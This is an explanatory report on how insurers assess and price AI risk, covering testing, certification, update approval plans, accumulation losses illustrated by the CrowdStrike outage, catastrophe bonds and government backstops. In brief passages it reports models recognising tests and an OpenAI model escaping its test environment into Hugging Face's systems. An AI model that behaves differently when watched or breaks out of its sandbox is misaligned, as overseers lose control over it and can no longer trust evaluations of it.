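A customer who knows no more about the risk than the insurer can't take advantage of what the insurer doesn't know. The insurer may still charge extra for the uncertainty, but it doesn't have to fear that only the riskiest customers will accept its price. However, the customer may learn more during the policy year. If a firm discovers in June that people can talk its AI agent into false refunds, it has a reason to buy a higher limit before telling anyone.

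Sometimes the vendor knows about a planned change but the firm buying the policy doesn't. The vendor of the school-kitchen purchasing assistant may have planned in January to let it place orders by itself from June, while neither the firm that used it nor the firm's insurer knew.

An insurer can learn about a customer's conduct from honest answers, but it can discover an ability that nobody knows about only by testing. It has to inspect conduct one customer at a time, whereas it can test a popular model once and use the result for every customer who runs it. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports that running one broad set of tests, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. In the example above, that is all a careful firm could spend, but it comes to only $50 per firm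 if all 100 firms use the same model.

### Five ways of finding out

| Method | What the insurer learns | What happens after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How the customer describes its use of AI and its safeguards | Answers can become wrong the same day, and the insurer may not ask again until renewal |
| External scanning | Which of the customer's systems face the internet, and some of their weaknesses | The insurer can scan again the next day |
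| Audit | Whether records, permissions and procedures match the customer's description | Findings about the product become out of date, but findings about procedures last longer |
| Test before cover | How the product behaves on chosen tasks | Results become unreliable at once if the update affects those tasks |
| Monitoring during cover | How the product performs in real use | New results replace old ones, but take time to accumulate |

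Questionnaires are the cheapest way for an insurer to find out about a product. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI website, recommends that insurers copy the long forms that cyber insurers use and reward good safeguards with lower premiums. Those forms have a mixed record in cyber insurance. Answers can also go out of date. In January the food-buying firm could have truthfully answered that no AI system placed orders without an employee's approval, but by the end of June that answer was wrong.

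External scanning is easy to repeat but reveals little about a company's internal systems. An insurer can see that a hotel has a chatbot on its website, and could ask it about refunds every morning, but scanning won't show that another assistant inside the hotel's network has permission to pay suppliers.

An audit lets the insurer look inside the firm, and the findings that stay useful longest are about how the firm handles change. If an auditor confirms that a firm tests every new version on old cases before using it, that finding is still useful after the next update, while a test of the current version may not be. But procedures can't prevent every surprise, and a firm can follow a good procedure and still use poor tests.

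Monitoring deals with change best, but its speed depends on how soon someone learns whether the product's output was right. A bank usually finds out about a fraudulent payment within weeks, and about a bad mortgage only after years. Customers may also be reluctant to share logs that contain private data, or that a claimant's lawyer could later demand. Monitoring helps an insurer only if the policy lets the insurer act on the findings before renewal.

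Insurers seem to do little of this for AI so far. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for insurers at Lloyd's, asked its members about possible AI losses. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters (*LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*, 2026). Respondents could choose among 65 scenarios, so most scenarios drew too few answers to analyse. The association reported on four, with between 6 and 19 responses each.

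Many respondents found the questions difficult. The Lloyd's Market Association explains that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data about it when they write policies. The answers were still fairly confident. In one scenario, a professional firm gives clients bad advice because of an AI error. A third of respondents didn't know whether customers were testing their AI adequately, yet 89% considered customers' risk management adequate, so some must have reached that view without knowing about the testing. Most respondents (58%) also thought that a loss of this kind could use up the whole policy limit, so their confidence didn't come from expecting small losses. Allianz's *AI Risk* notes that AI's part in a loss is often hard to prove, so insurers may not soon learn from claims if their confidence is misplaced.

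### How Munich Re insures an error rate

Munich Re tests models before insuring them. Its aiSure policies can pay when a model performs worse than promised, without a lawsuit or proof of carelessness. For example, a vendor might sell banks a model that spots fraudulent card payments and guarantee that it will catch at least 98% of them. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* uses this figure as an example of such a guarantee.

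Munich Re begins by examining how the vendor builds and maintains the model. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the insurer looks for problems such as unrepresentative training data and checks how the vendor monitors and updates the model.

The insurer then compares the model's past predictions with what happened. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, lists stress tests and checks on how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. For instance, a fraud detection model might do well on small payments and badly on large ones. All this requires the vendor's cooperation, as Munich Re's Michael Berger says in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*. It also requires a record of past predictions and outcomes, which a new product doesn't have.

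According to Emerj, an AI research firm, Munich Re uses the history to estimate how much the model's performance is likely to vary, and the guarantee depends on that estimate. Suppose the fraud model catches 98.8% of fraud in an average year, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The guaranteed 98% is then two standard deviations below the average. If the results follow a normal distribution, the model will fall short in about 2.3% of years. A less consistent model with the same average would fall short more often, so its vendor would pay a higher premium.

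During the policy, the banks count the fraud that the model misses. If criminals attempt 100,000 fraudulent payments of $300 each and the model catches 97%, it misses 3,000, which is 1,000 more than the guarantee allows. If the guarantee covers the excess, the vendor owes the banks $300,000 and Munich Re reimburses the vendor, without anyone having to establish why the model did badly.

Prosiegel distinguishes two kinds of model drift. In covariate shift, the model receives a different mix of inputs, as it would if a bank expanded into a country with unfamiliar shopping habits. In concept drift, the same input comes to mean something else, as it would if criminals learned to imitate honest customers and a previously harmless pattern of payments now often meant fraud. If drift lowered the fraud model's average from 98.8% to 98.4%, the chance of it falling below 98% in a year and triggering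 a payout would rise from 2.3% to about 16%.

Berger describes real claims of this kind in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024). In one, a fraud model happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data contained. In another, the data changed, the customer's monitoring didn't detect the change quickly enough, and restoring the model's performance took a couple of months. Munich Re had not seen a loss caused by a data-science team's mistake. This is encouraging, but every customer had passed Munich Re's checks, and firms that make such mistakes are less likely to pass.

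### Why this is harder for a general-purpose agent

Most of the examples on Munich Re's *aiSure* page are models that do one job, such as detecting fraud, valuing luxury goods or giving early warning of earthquakes. Somebody can later check whether such a model's answers were right.

A general-purpose model has no single error rate. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* calls it nearly impossible to set a constant performance threshold for a model that people use indiscriminately for many tasks. It recommends testing the model on one specified task, restricting what users may ask, and defining in advance what counts as a false or harmful answer. Munich Re can then treat the system much like a fraud-detection model. The company says it can insure any type of model, including generative AI, but in practice this approach insures only a particular use of the model.

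The food-buying firm could probably get such a guarantee for matching ingredients to product codes. A guarantee for an assistant that also negotiates with suppliers, pays them and handles complaints would be much harder to write, because the tests would need to cover each activity and some combinations that nobody had thought of.

Error rates also don't measure the size of each error. The fraud model's mistakes cost about $300 each, so counting them gives a good estimate of the loss. But a purchasing agent could handle 99.9% of its orders correctly and still cause its entire loss for the year with one delivery of almond flour. Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent, small losses. A policy could instead cover the agent doing worse than a person would. In one example from Munich Re, a bank uses AI to value houses, and the insurance pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer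 would not have made. This standard is harder to check than an accuracy threshold such as 98%, because two experts may disagree about what a careful valuer would have done.

The customer also may not control the model. For services built on another company's model, *Insuring Generative AI* proposes close monitoring and allowing Munich Re to pause the cover, change the threshold or change the premium. These options keep the risk manageable for Munich Re, but a pause leaves the customer without cover just as the model gets worse, and a lower threshold makes the customer bear errors that it had paid to insure.

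### Models that insurers can't test

In June 2026, Gallagher Re argued that insurers are left pricing uncertainty rather than risk, partly because outsiders can't freely test restricted models. The broker's main example was Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to vetted partners because it was good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

Gallagher Re also finds published test scores of little use for pricing. On several popular tests, the best models all score close to the maximum. For example, Risk & Insurance reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on a test of advanced science and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98% on a programming test. Developers increasingly train models on test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, warns that insurers may end up treating a developer's size and brand as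 evidence of safety (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*).

Saturation is probably the easier problem, because researchers can write harder tests. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 separated models clearly in 2026. But harder tests still measure what a model can do, and a model that can solve difficult physics problems can still invent a refund policy. An insurer needs to know how often the model fails in use and how much those failures cost.

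Restricted models can still receive independent scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos and published its findings. It also found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well on the same tests of the ability to attack computer systems. An insurer could therefore learn something about a restricted model by comparing it with a publicly available one.

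Gallagher Re replies that insurers need wider access than this, but whether they do depends on what they are insuring. The institute's results help a cyber insurer estimate how dangerous attackers may become, which matters for all its customers. They are much less helpful for insuring a business that uses the model to advise its clients, because the model's skill at hacking is little evidence of the quality of its advice. Few businesses can use a restricted model, though, so for now this lack of information mainly affects insurers of the developer and its partners.

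Even with more access, an insurer's findings would go out of date as the product changed. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, reports that Gallagher Re also wants evaluators to keep testing models as developers update them. Some recent models show signs of recognising tests, so even a thorough evaluation may not reveal how they behave in actual use.

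### Certificates, and who chooses the examiner

If every insurer tested every product, much of the work would be duplication. A certificate lets many insurers and customers rely on one examination.

AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and data privacy. Examiners try to make the agent misbehave, and auditors check the company's procedures. BSI, the British standards body, audits governance and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The audit is annual, with technical retests every quarter. An update released at a random time will wait about six weeks on average for the next retest, and up to three months.

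The certificate can help a company get insurance. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, obtained cover for them along with its certification, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, has joined AIUC in offering a certification of the business risks of AI systems.

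AIUC offers its standard, audits and insurance together, according to Insurance Journal (2025), while other industries often separate these roles. Combining them could encourage AIUC to audit honestly, because lax audits would cause losses on its own policies. But other insurers carry most of that risk, so AIUC may earn fees from certificates without paying much for those it shouldn't have issued. Its early investors also include Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

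Some lawmakers want the state to set safety goals for developers of the most advanced models and license private, independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have required the largest developers to hire such organisations. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without giving it full immunity.

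In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. He compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient because banks that issued securities could shop around for a good rating. Supporters of verification answer that the state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil replies that the state would need enough expertise to judge the verifier's work, and the proposals exist because governments are thought to lack that expertise.

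Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they insist on a trustworthy mark. But an AI model may injure people who never bought anything from its developer. He adds that fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, backed the laboratory in its early years.

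Weil's objection is weaker for AIUC-1. A business that buys a purchasing agent will bear the losses from many of the agent's mistakes, so it has a reason to prefer a strict certificate. The objection is stronger where the likely victims are strangers. One remedy would be to have the insurer choose the examiner, even if the developer ultimately pays through its premium. Weil allows for this in his larger proposal to require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay for its own mistakes, at least up to the policy limit.

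### Approving updates in advance

Medical-device law offers another way to deal with updates. In the United States, a company often needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a software change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

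Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a company's plan for changing a device should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol includes the results a new version must achieve before release. For example, a plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow the company to retrain it for new brands of scanner, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that finds 93% can't be released under the plan. Neither can one that looks for tumours instead, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

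An insurance policy could copy much of this. The food-buying firm and its insurer might agree in January that the firm can adopt any new version of its assistant that correctly repeats 500 past orders. The firm would send the results to the insurer, and the premium would stay the same. If a version failed, the firm could keep using the old one with full cover. The plan would not include letting the assistant place orders without an employee's approval, so the firm would have to negotiate with the insurer before allowing that.

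This would avoid some problems of a clause that requires customers to report every important change. The firm would know beforehand which updates it could install, and the insurer wouldn't have to read about hundreds of harmless ones. Weil proposes a similar division for AI developers. Ordinary updates within the range the insurer has evaluated would stay under the existing policy, while a major new training run, or abilities beyond that range, would lead the insurer to reassess the risk.

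The tests would have to be large to show that errors are rare. If the assistant repeats 500 orders without an error, the insurer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.6%. A firm that places 20,000 orders a year could still get 120 of them wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 orders without an error. The assistant's developer might also have trained it on the same orders, so the insurer should keep some of them secret.

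A plan is also useless if the firm can't refuse an update. A device maker decides when to release its own software, but the food-buying firm's vendor may replace the model without asking. The insurer would have to require the firm to buy a fixed version, with enough notice to test the next one. Large vendors might offer this, but a firm with a $5,000 monthly contract can't do much if they refuse. Such plans would suit developers and deployers that can hold back a new version better than they would suit most small businesses.

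The FDA can act against a company that departs from its plan, but an insurer's main sanction is to refuse a claim, which could leave the victim unpaid. In an arrangement modelled on Britain's law on automated cars, the insurer could pay an injured third party first and then recover the money from the customer who ignored the plan.

Unexpected changes are the hardest to include in a plan. The FDA's plans work because the company can describe what the next version should do, and the stroke software does one job. Nobody can list the abilities that users will discover in a general-purpose agent. An insurer might do better to base the plan on what the agent is allowed to do, for example by permitting purchases only from approved suppliers and up to $2,000 each. Those limits would still limit losses after an upgrade if ordinary software outside the model enforces them and the model can't get around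 it. That is a large assumption for the most capable models, since the OpenAI model that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was supposed to stay inside its test environment.

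## One fault in many customers at once

An insurer that covers a hundred users of the same AI model has to test the model only once, but one fault in it could bring a hundred claims. Insurers call this accumulation, the build-up of losses across many policies from one cause.

Most insurance depends on losses being independent. A fire in one bakery doesn't make a fire in another city's bakery more likely, so an insurer that covers thousands of bakeries can predict its total claims quite well without knowing which ones will burn. This is called pooling, and it fails if every bakery's oven runs the same software and the maker sends them all a bad update at once.

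### Why selling more policies doesn't help

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to firms that use AI agents, and each policy produces an average of 0.02 claims a year. The insurer expects 20 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so most years will have between 11 and 29 claims.

Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and each year there is a 10% chance that a faulty update doubles everyone's claim rate to 4%. The insurer expects 20 claims in an ordinary year and 40 in a bad one, or 22 on average. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, now has two parts. One comes from ordinary luck and the other from the shared update:

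variance = 22 + 0.1 × 0.9 × (40 − 20)² = 22 + 36 = 58

The standard deviation is the square root of 58, or about 7.6. The average has risen by 10% and the standard deviation by about 70%.

The usual remedy for an uncertain total is to sell more policies. This works for the luck but not for the update:

| Policies | Independent claims | With the shared update |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20, give or take 4.5 (22%) | 22, give or take 7.6 (35%) |
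| 100,000 | 2,000, give or take 45 (2%) | 2,200, give or take 602 (27%) |

With a million policies the last figure would still be 27%.

An insurer could absorb the losses in this example. If it prices for 22 claims and aims to pay out 65% of premiums, it pays out 59% in an ordinary year and 118% in a bad one. A rarer and more severe fault is much harder to insure. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an update causes a claim from every one of the 1,000 customers. The expected number of claims rises from 20 to about 30, so in theory the premium has to rise only by half. But in the bad year the insurer must pay 1,000 claims, about 34 times what it collected for claims that year, and it needs that money available from the first day. Leung and colleagues conclude that no customer would pay a premium large enough to cover the worst shared loss.

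Reinsurers normally handle many simultaneous claims by spreading risks across the world, so that Florida's hurricanes and Japan's earthquakes balance out. That doesn't help much if customers in both places use the same model, because one fault can affect them all at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured case so far involved ordinary software. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a Falcon update for Windows machines. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the update supplied 21 fields of data where the program expected 20. The machines crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

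Those devices belonged to important customers. *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), an analysis by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, notes that CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 client organisations, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The outage led airlines to cancel or delay more than 7,000 flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and shops.

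Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. About a quarter of those companies were affected, and they lost an average of $44 million each. The six airlines lost an average of $143 million each, and manufacturers $6 million. These are early estimates from an interested party, since Parametrix sells insurance against outages and published them five days after the outage. Guidewire, which models cyber losses, put the economic loss at only $1 billion to $3 billion.

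Estimates of the insured loss were much closer together. Carrier Management (2024) reports the estimate from Property Claim Services (PCS), a Verisk unit that tracks catastrophes. Artemis, a news site on catastrophe bonds, reports Coalition's estimate.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| PCS | Cyber insurance worldwide | At least $250 million |
| Coalition | Cyber insurance in the United States | $270 million to $960 million |
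| Guy Carpenter | Cyber insurance worldwide | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CyberCube | Cyber insurance, without CrowdStrike's own policies | $372 million to $1.4 billion |
| Parametrix | Fortune 500 companies only | $540 million to $1.08 billion |

Guy Carpenter's range is 2% to 6% of its $15.8 billion estimate of the premiums cyber insurers collected. Even the top of the range is about a third of the insured loss from NotPetya in 2017.

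Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, because large companies have large retentions (the first part of a loss, which they bear themselves) and buy low limits compared with what an outage can cost. United Airlines had a retention of $50 million. A company with that retention and the average loss of $44 million would have received nothing.

Most cyber policies also have a waiting period, and pay for an interruption only if it lasts longer. Guy Carpenter puts the usual period at 4 to 12 hours, and S&P Global at 8 to 12. If a retailer loses $100,000 an hour for ten hours and its policy excludes the first eight, it loses $1 million and its insurer pays $200,000. CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, so many customers were running again before their waiting periods ended.

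Victims of a cyberattack claim for investigators, lawyers, restored data and ransoms, but the outage was not an attack and caused almost none of these costs. That left lost business, which some policies cover only after an attack unless the customer has added cover for "system failure". This added cover often has a lower limit of its own. Guy Carpenter also estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. Fortune (2024) describes the insurance response as muted for one of the biggest cyber incidents.

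### Two years of claims and lawsuits

A year later, people in the cyber insurance industry called the financial effect negligible but the event a "close call", according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*. Premiums did not rise much. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes this as a sign that insurers had already allowed for events of this size. He adds that cyber insurers owe their profits partly to exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. The exclusions and limits seem the more important explanation here. Most customers fixed the fault within a day, so it mainly tested the waiting periods and provides little evidence of how insurers would cope with a week-long outage.

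Some claims are still in dispute. Romero (2026), in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, describes a lawsuit that Homesite, one of United's insurers, filed on 20 July 2026, two years after the outage. United's systems were fully back within about three days, but the airline took eleven months to submit its claim. Homesite covers half of a $10 million layer of insurance, so it would pay at most $5 million. That layer sits above a $50 million retention and $45 million of other cover, so Homesite should owe something only if United's covered loss exceeds $95 million.

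Homesite and United mainly disagree about money that Homesite believes United recovered from others. The actual loss isn't public, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the loss was $120 million and United got $30 million back. If United must subtract the $30 million first, its loss is $90 million, the insurers below Homesite pay $40 million, and Homesite pays nothing. If United can count the $30 million towards its own retention, the insured part is $70 million and Homesite owes its full $5 million. The two sides also disagree about whether travel vouchers were legally required compensation or goodwill gestures, and about lost revenue on later flights that ran on time.

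CrowdStrike itself has paid little. It gave customers about $60 million in credits, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Passengers sued the company for negligence, but a district court dismissed their case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in May (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Courts have also dismissed the shareholders' lawsuits. In its accounts for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says it expects its insurance to cover all of them.

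The exception is Delta Air Lines, which is suing CrowdStrike in Georgia over losses it puts at more than $500 million, according to SecurityWeek. That is more than half of what Parametrix estimated for all six airlines together, so either the estimate was low or the claim is high. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal of help. In May 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead.

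### Would a faulty AI model do the same?

Thousands of unrelated firms now use the same few AI models to screen job applicants, assess loans, research the law and answer customers. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers this kind of accumulation of losses across insurers. They also point out that a hurricane has a name, a date and a wind speed, while a slight decline in a model's answers to medical questions has no obvious start and no agreed scale of severity.

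CSIS argues that AI is worse than cyber risk for faults that hit many customers at once, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. That is true of most breaches, but a bad update can hit many customers together, as CrowdStrike's did, and CSIS itself uses CrowdStrike as its example of simultaneous losses. AI probably differs from other software only in degree.

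The calculation with 1,000 policies assumed that an update reaches every customer and harms each of them for a whole year. In practice, customers buy from different providers, stay on different versions, write their own instructions for the model and add their own checks. A provider can also withdraw a bad update.

Suppose the insurer has 100,000 customers, and only 30,000 of them use the affected provider and take its updates automatically. If the fault doubles their claim rate and nobody notices for a year, it causes 600 extra claims instead of 2,000. The standard deviation falls from 27% of the mean to 9%. If the provider withdraws the update after a month, there are 50 extra claims, and the standard deviation is about 2.4%, almost the same as for independent risks. A staged release would help further, because the provider could catch a fault among the first 1% of customers before it reached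 the rest.

So accumulation depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices the fault. CrowdStrike's was easy to notice because the screens turned blue. An AI model that gives slightly wrong tax advice keeps working, and its users may learn of the errors only when the tax office writes to them a year later. By then most of them have filed their returns, and going back to the old model wouldn't correct those. CrowdStrike's quick fix had a similar limit, because many crashed machines couldn't download it and staff had to repair them by hand.

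Variety also tends to shrink over time, because providers retire old versions and push customers onto the same new ones. A firm may believe it has two suppliers when both run on the same underlying model. For this reason, Leung and colleagues count a second provider as protection only if the customer could actually switch to it. Insurers can also diversify their customers. Parametrix notes that an insurer of very large companies would have lost far more from the CrowdStrike outage, relative to its premiums, than one with many small customers.

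Policyholders can also share a weakness that no update introduced. Suppose somebody discovers a mathematical flaw in a widely used encryption method. Banks, shops and makers of connected locks may all depend on that method, so the risk on all their policies would rise at once even though nobody had changed their products. A vendor can withdraw a bad update in an hour, but replacing an encryption method takes far longer because the software at both ends of every connection must change.

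### How insurers and reinsurers limit the damage

An insurer's simplest protection is to pay less when many customers suffer losses at once. *CrowdStrike outage*, a guide by the law firm Clayton Utz, advises policyholders to check whether their cyber policy excludes a "widespread event" or has a lower limit for one. A firm with a $5 million policy might have only $500,000 of cover if the same fault hits thousands of others. This keeps the insurer solvent, but the customer's loss is as large as if it were the only victim.

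Reinsurers use event limits, so what they pay can depend on whether many losses count as one event. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay an insurer's losses from any one event above $10 million, up to another $40 million. A faulty model gives bad tax advice for three months, and 300 of the insurer's customers lose $100,000 each, or $30 million in all. If this is one event, the insurer bears $10 million and the reinsurer pays $20 million. If each customer's loss is a separate event, none comes near $10 million and the reinsurer pays nothing. Property reinsurers often settle this with a clause that treats all damage from a storm within, say, 72 hours as one event. Such a clause is harder to write for a model that was wrong for three months.

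According to Leung and colleagues, reinsurers have two main options. They can treat the failure of a widely used model like a named storm, with its own limit, or exclude it and let insurers buy separate cover. The researchers expect lower limits and exclusions for provider failures to appear well before any government scheme.

To set a sensible limit, an insurer has to estimate how much a shared fault could cost, and with little history to go on, it uses scenarios. Guy Carpenter estimated the CrowdStrike loss by taking similar outages from existing computer models, adjusting them for the number of affected Windows machines and the length of the outage, and leaving out costs that arise only from attacks. An insurer could do the same for AI. For example, 400 of its 1,000 customers might use one provider. If a quarter of those 400 had a claim after a serious data leak, and the average claim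 were $300,000, the insurer would owe $30 million. Knowing this, the insurer can buy reinsurance for that amount or stop selling to that provider's customers.

This requires the insurer to know which model each customer uses, and in policies with silent AI cover it probably never asked. It also works only for events that somebody has imagined. Before the CrowdStrike outage, some models of cyber catastrophes included only malicious attacks. Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they recognise them. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident records were closer to the insurers' figure. By contrast, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge until September 2001.

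Guy Carpenter counts five medium-sized cyber events between May 2023 and mid-2024 that it calls "Kitty Cats" (small catastrophes). An insurer can easily survive one, but several in one year could add more than ten percentage points to the industry's loss ratio. The Casualty Actuarial Society puts later outages at Amazon and Microsoft in the same group, and reports that the two companies have about half of the cloud computing market.

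### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also pass a shared loss to investors. An insurer or other sponsor sets up a separate company that sells bonds and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the sponsor pays the investors interest, which works like a premium. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the investors' money goes to the sponsor. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends. Because the investors put up the money at the start, the sponsor doesn't have to worry about whether they can pay after a disaster.

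Catastrophe bonds already cover hurricanes, earthquakes and cyberattacks. Artemis reported that an industry loss below $1 billion from the CrowdStrike outage would not threaten any of the cyber bonds then in force.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes catastrophe bonds for disasters caused by advanced AI. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so uncertain. The developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five large developers each paid $10 million, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Delta's claim against CrowdStrike alone would use all of it. The commentary projects that the market will grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if governments require the bonds or investors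 gain confidence.

The hardest part of designing an AI bond is defining the disaster that triggers payment. A bond that pays after a court awards damages would be accurate but could take years. One that pays after a measurable event, such as a six-hour outage, would be fast but might pay when nobody was harmed, or fail to pay when many were. A bond could also pay when the industry's total AI losses pass a set amount, but then a careless developer would benefit from other developers' care. Leung and colleagues say no AI bonds exist yet because there is no accepted trigger.

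Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also push down AI shares, which many of the same investors own. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds, the danger must be greater than developers assume, but that doesn't follow, since investors might stay away because the trigger is vague. Underwriters similarly charge more when experts disagree, even if the average estimate stays the same.

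### When the state takes the top layer

Governments have stepped in several times when private insurers would not cover the largest shared losses. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations, and has since extended it to 2065. Under the Act's first layer, each station now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the second layer requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide on further compensation, although CSIS describes the federal government as backing both layers.

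Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in the City of London led reinsurers to stop offering terrorism cover for commercial property. Insurers pay premiums into a shared fund, and the Treasury has promised to lend the fund any money it lacks to pay claims. Since 2018, Pool Re has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, according to Trout. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover then rose more than 275-fold. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the act, when the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism and total insured losses pass $200 million, each insurer pays its own losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines concerned. The government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of losses would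 pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the government can recover some of the money later through a charge on policyholders.

These schemes cover only reactor accidents and terrorism, so they would not have paid for the CrowdStrike outage and would not pay for a faulty AI update.

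### A backstop for AI

CSIS argues that Congress should prepare a similar scheme for AI, because one model's failure could cause more losses at once than private insurers can cover. It prefers the layers of Price-Anderson to the terrorism scheme, although its paper elsewhere calls for a terrorism-style backstop. Its figures come from Trout and colleagues' report on AI agents, which suggests about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. Government money would come last. CSIS wants the scheme introduced in stages, after a national database of AI incidents has shown what kinds of losses occur. The law would also have to define a model failure, set a minimum size for the losses, and specify who certifies them.

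CSIS itself acknowledges the difficulty that a faulty model, unlike a reactor accident, has no single site. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under a single regulator. A faulty model may be in use at thousands of firms across every industry, including some that don't know they use it, and somebody would have to decide which of their losses it caused.

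An industry fund for AI would also have far fewer contributors if only developers paid into it. Almost a hundred reactors share the nuclear layer. If five AI developers had to fill a $20 billion fund, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times the contribution for one reactor. Including the businesses that use AI would spread the cost, but many of them have no control over how developers test their models.

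Others doubt that AI needs such a scheme. CSIS reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey regard worries about insuring AI as exaggerated or unwarranted, and expect a private market to develop as it did for cyber. The CrowdStrike outage lends their view some support because insurers absorbed it easily, but that was partly because customers bore most of the loss. The outage was also short and injured few people.

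The main objection to a government backstop is that the guarantee can make people less careful long before it pays anything. CSIS overlooks this when it replies that if the optimists are right, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop creates severe moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Leung and colleagues rate a government backstop the worst for moral hazard of the six arrangements they compare. Trout and colleagues, who generally favour government involvement, say the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy.

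Suppose a developer has $5 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes a $20 billion disaster. Extra tests costing $20 million would halve that chance. Without a government backstop, the developer could lose all $5 billion, so the tests reduce its expected losses by 0.5% of that, or $25 million, and it runs them. If the government pays everything above the first $500 million, the tests reduce the developer's expected losses by only $2.5 million, and a developer that looks only at its own costs skips them.

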